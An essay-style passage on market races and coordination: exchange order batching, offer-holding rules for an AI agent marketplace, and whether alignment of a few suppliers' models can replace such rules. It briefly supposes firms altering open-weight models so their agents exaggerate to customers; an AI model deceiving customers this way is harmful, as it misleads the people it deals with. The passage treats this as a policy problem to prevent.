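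Some races continue even if every firm is careful. The economists Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied 43 days of messages to the London Stock Exchange in 2015 and found that traders raced to trade at outdated prices about once a minute for each major share. The typical race lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Ending these races would have reduced the cost of trading for other investors by about 17%. A trader that slows down alone loses, but an exchange could end the race by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and processing them together, so that arriving slightly earlier brings no advantage.

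The same method would suit the first-offer problem in the Microsoft market. A developer could train one company's agents to wait for more offers, which would help that company's customers. If the marketplace instead held all offers for a minute and delivered them in random order, businesses would gain nothing by answering first, whichever model the customers used. This marketplace rule would be more robust than the training, though it wouldn't help an agent that compares offers badly.

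How far alignment can replace such rules depends partly on how many companies supply the AI. If a few companies provide most agents, a change to their models reaches millions of participants at once, just as the ozone treaty only had to change what a few dozen manufacturers did. Such a change is less effective if firms can run modified copies of open-weight models, because a firm that profits from exaggeration can undo it.

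Agreements among competitors could prevent that, but the law has to distinguish agreements that help customers, such as two AI companies agreeing to keep their agents honest, from price-fixing, which harms them. Governments can avoid this difficulty by making the rule themselves, as they did for CFCs. A similar agreement on AI would need a way to check what systems others are running, and governments that can still enforce a rule against the companies that supply their revenue and advice. Trade restrictions would work only on countries that want access to members' markets.
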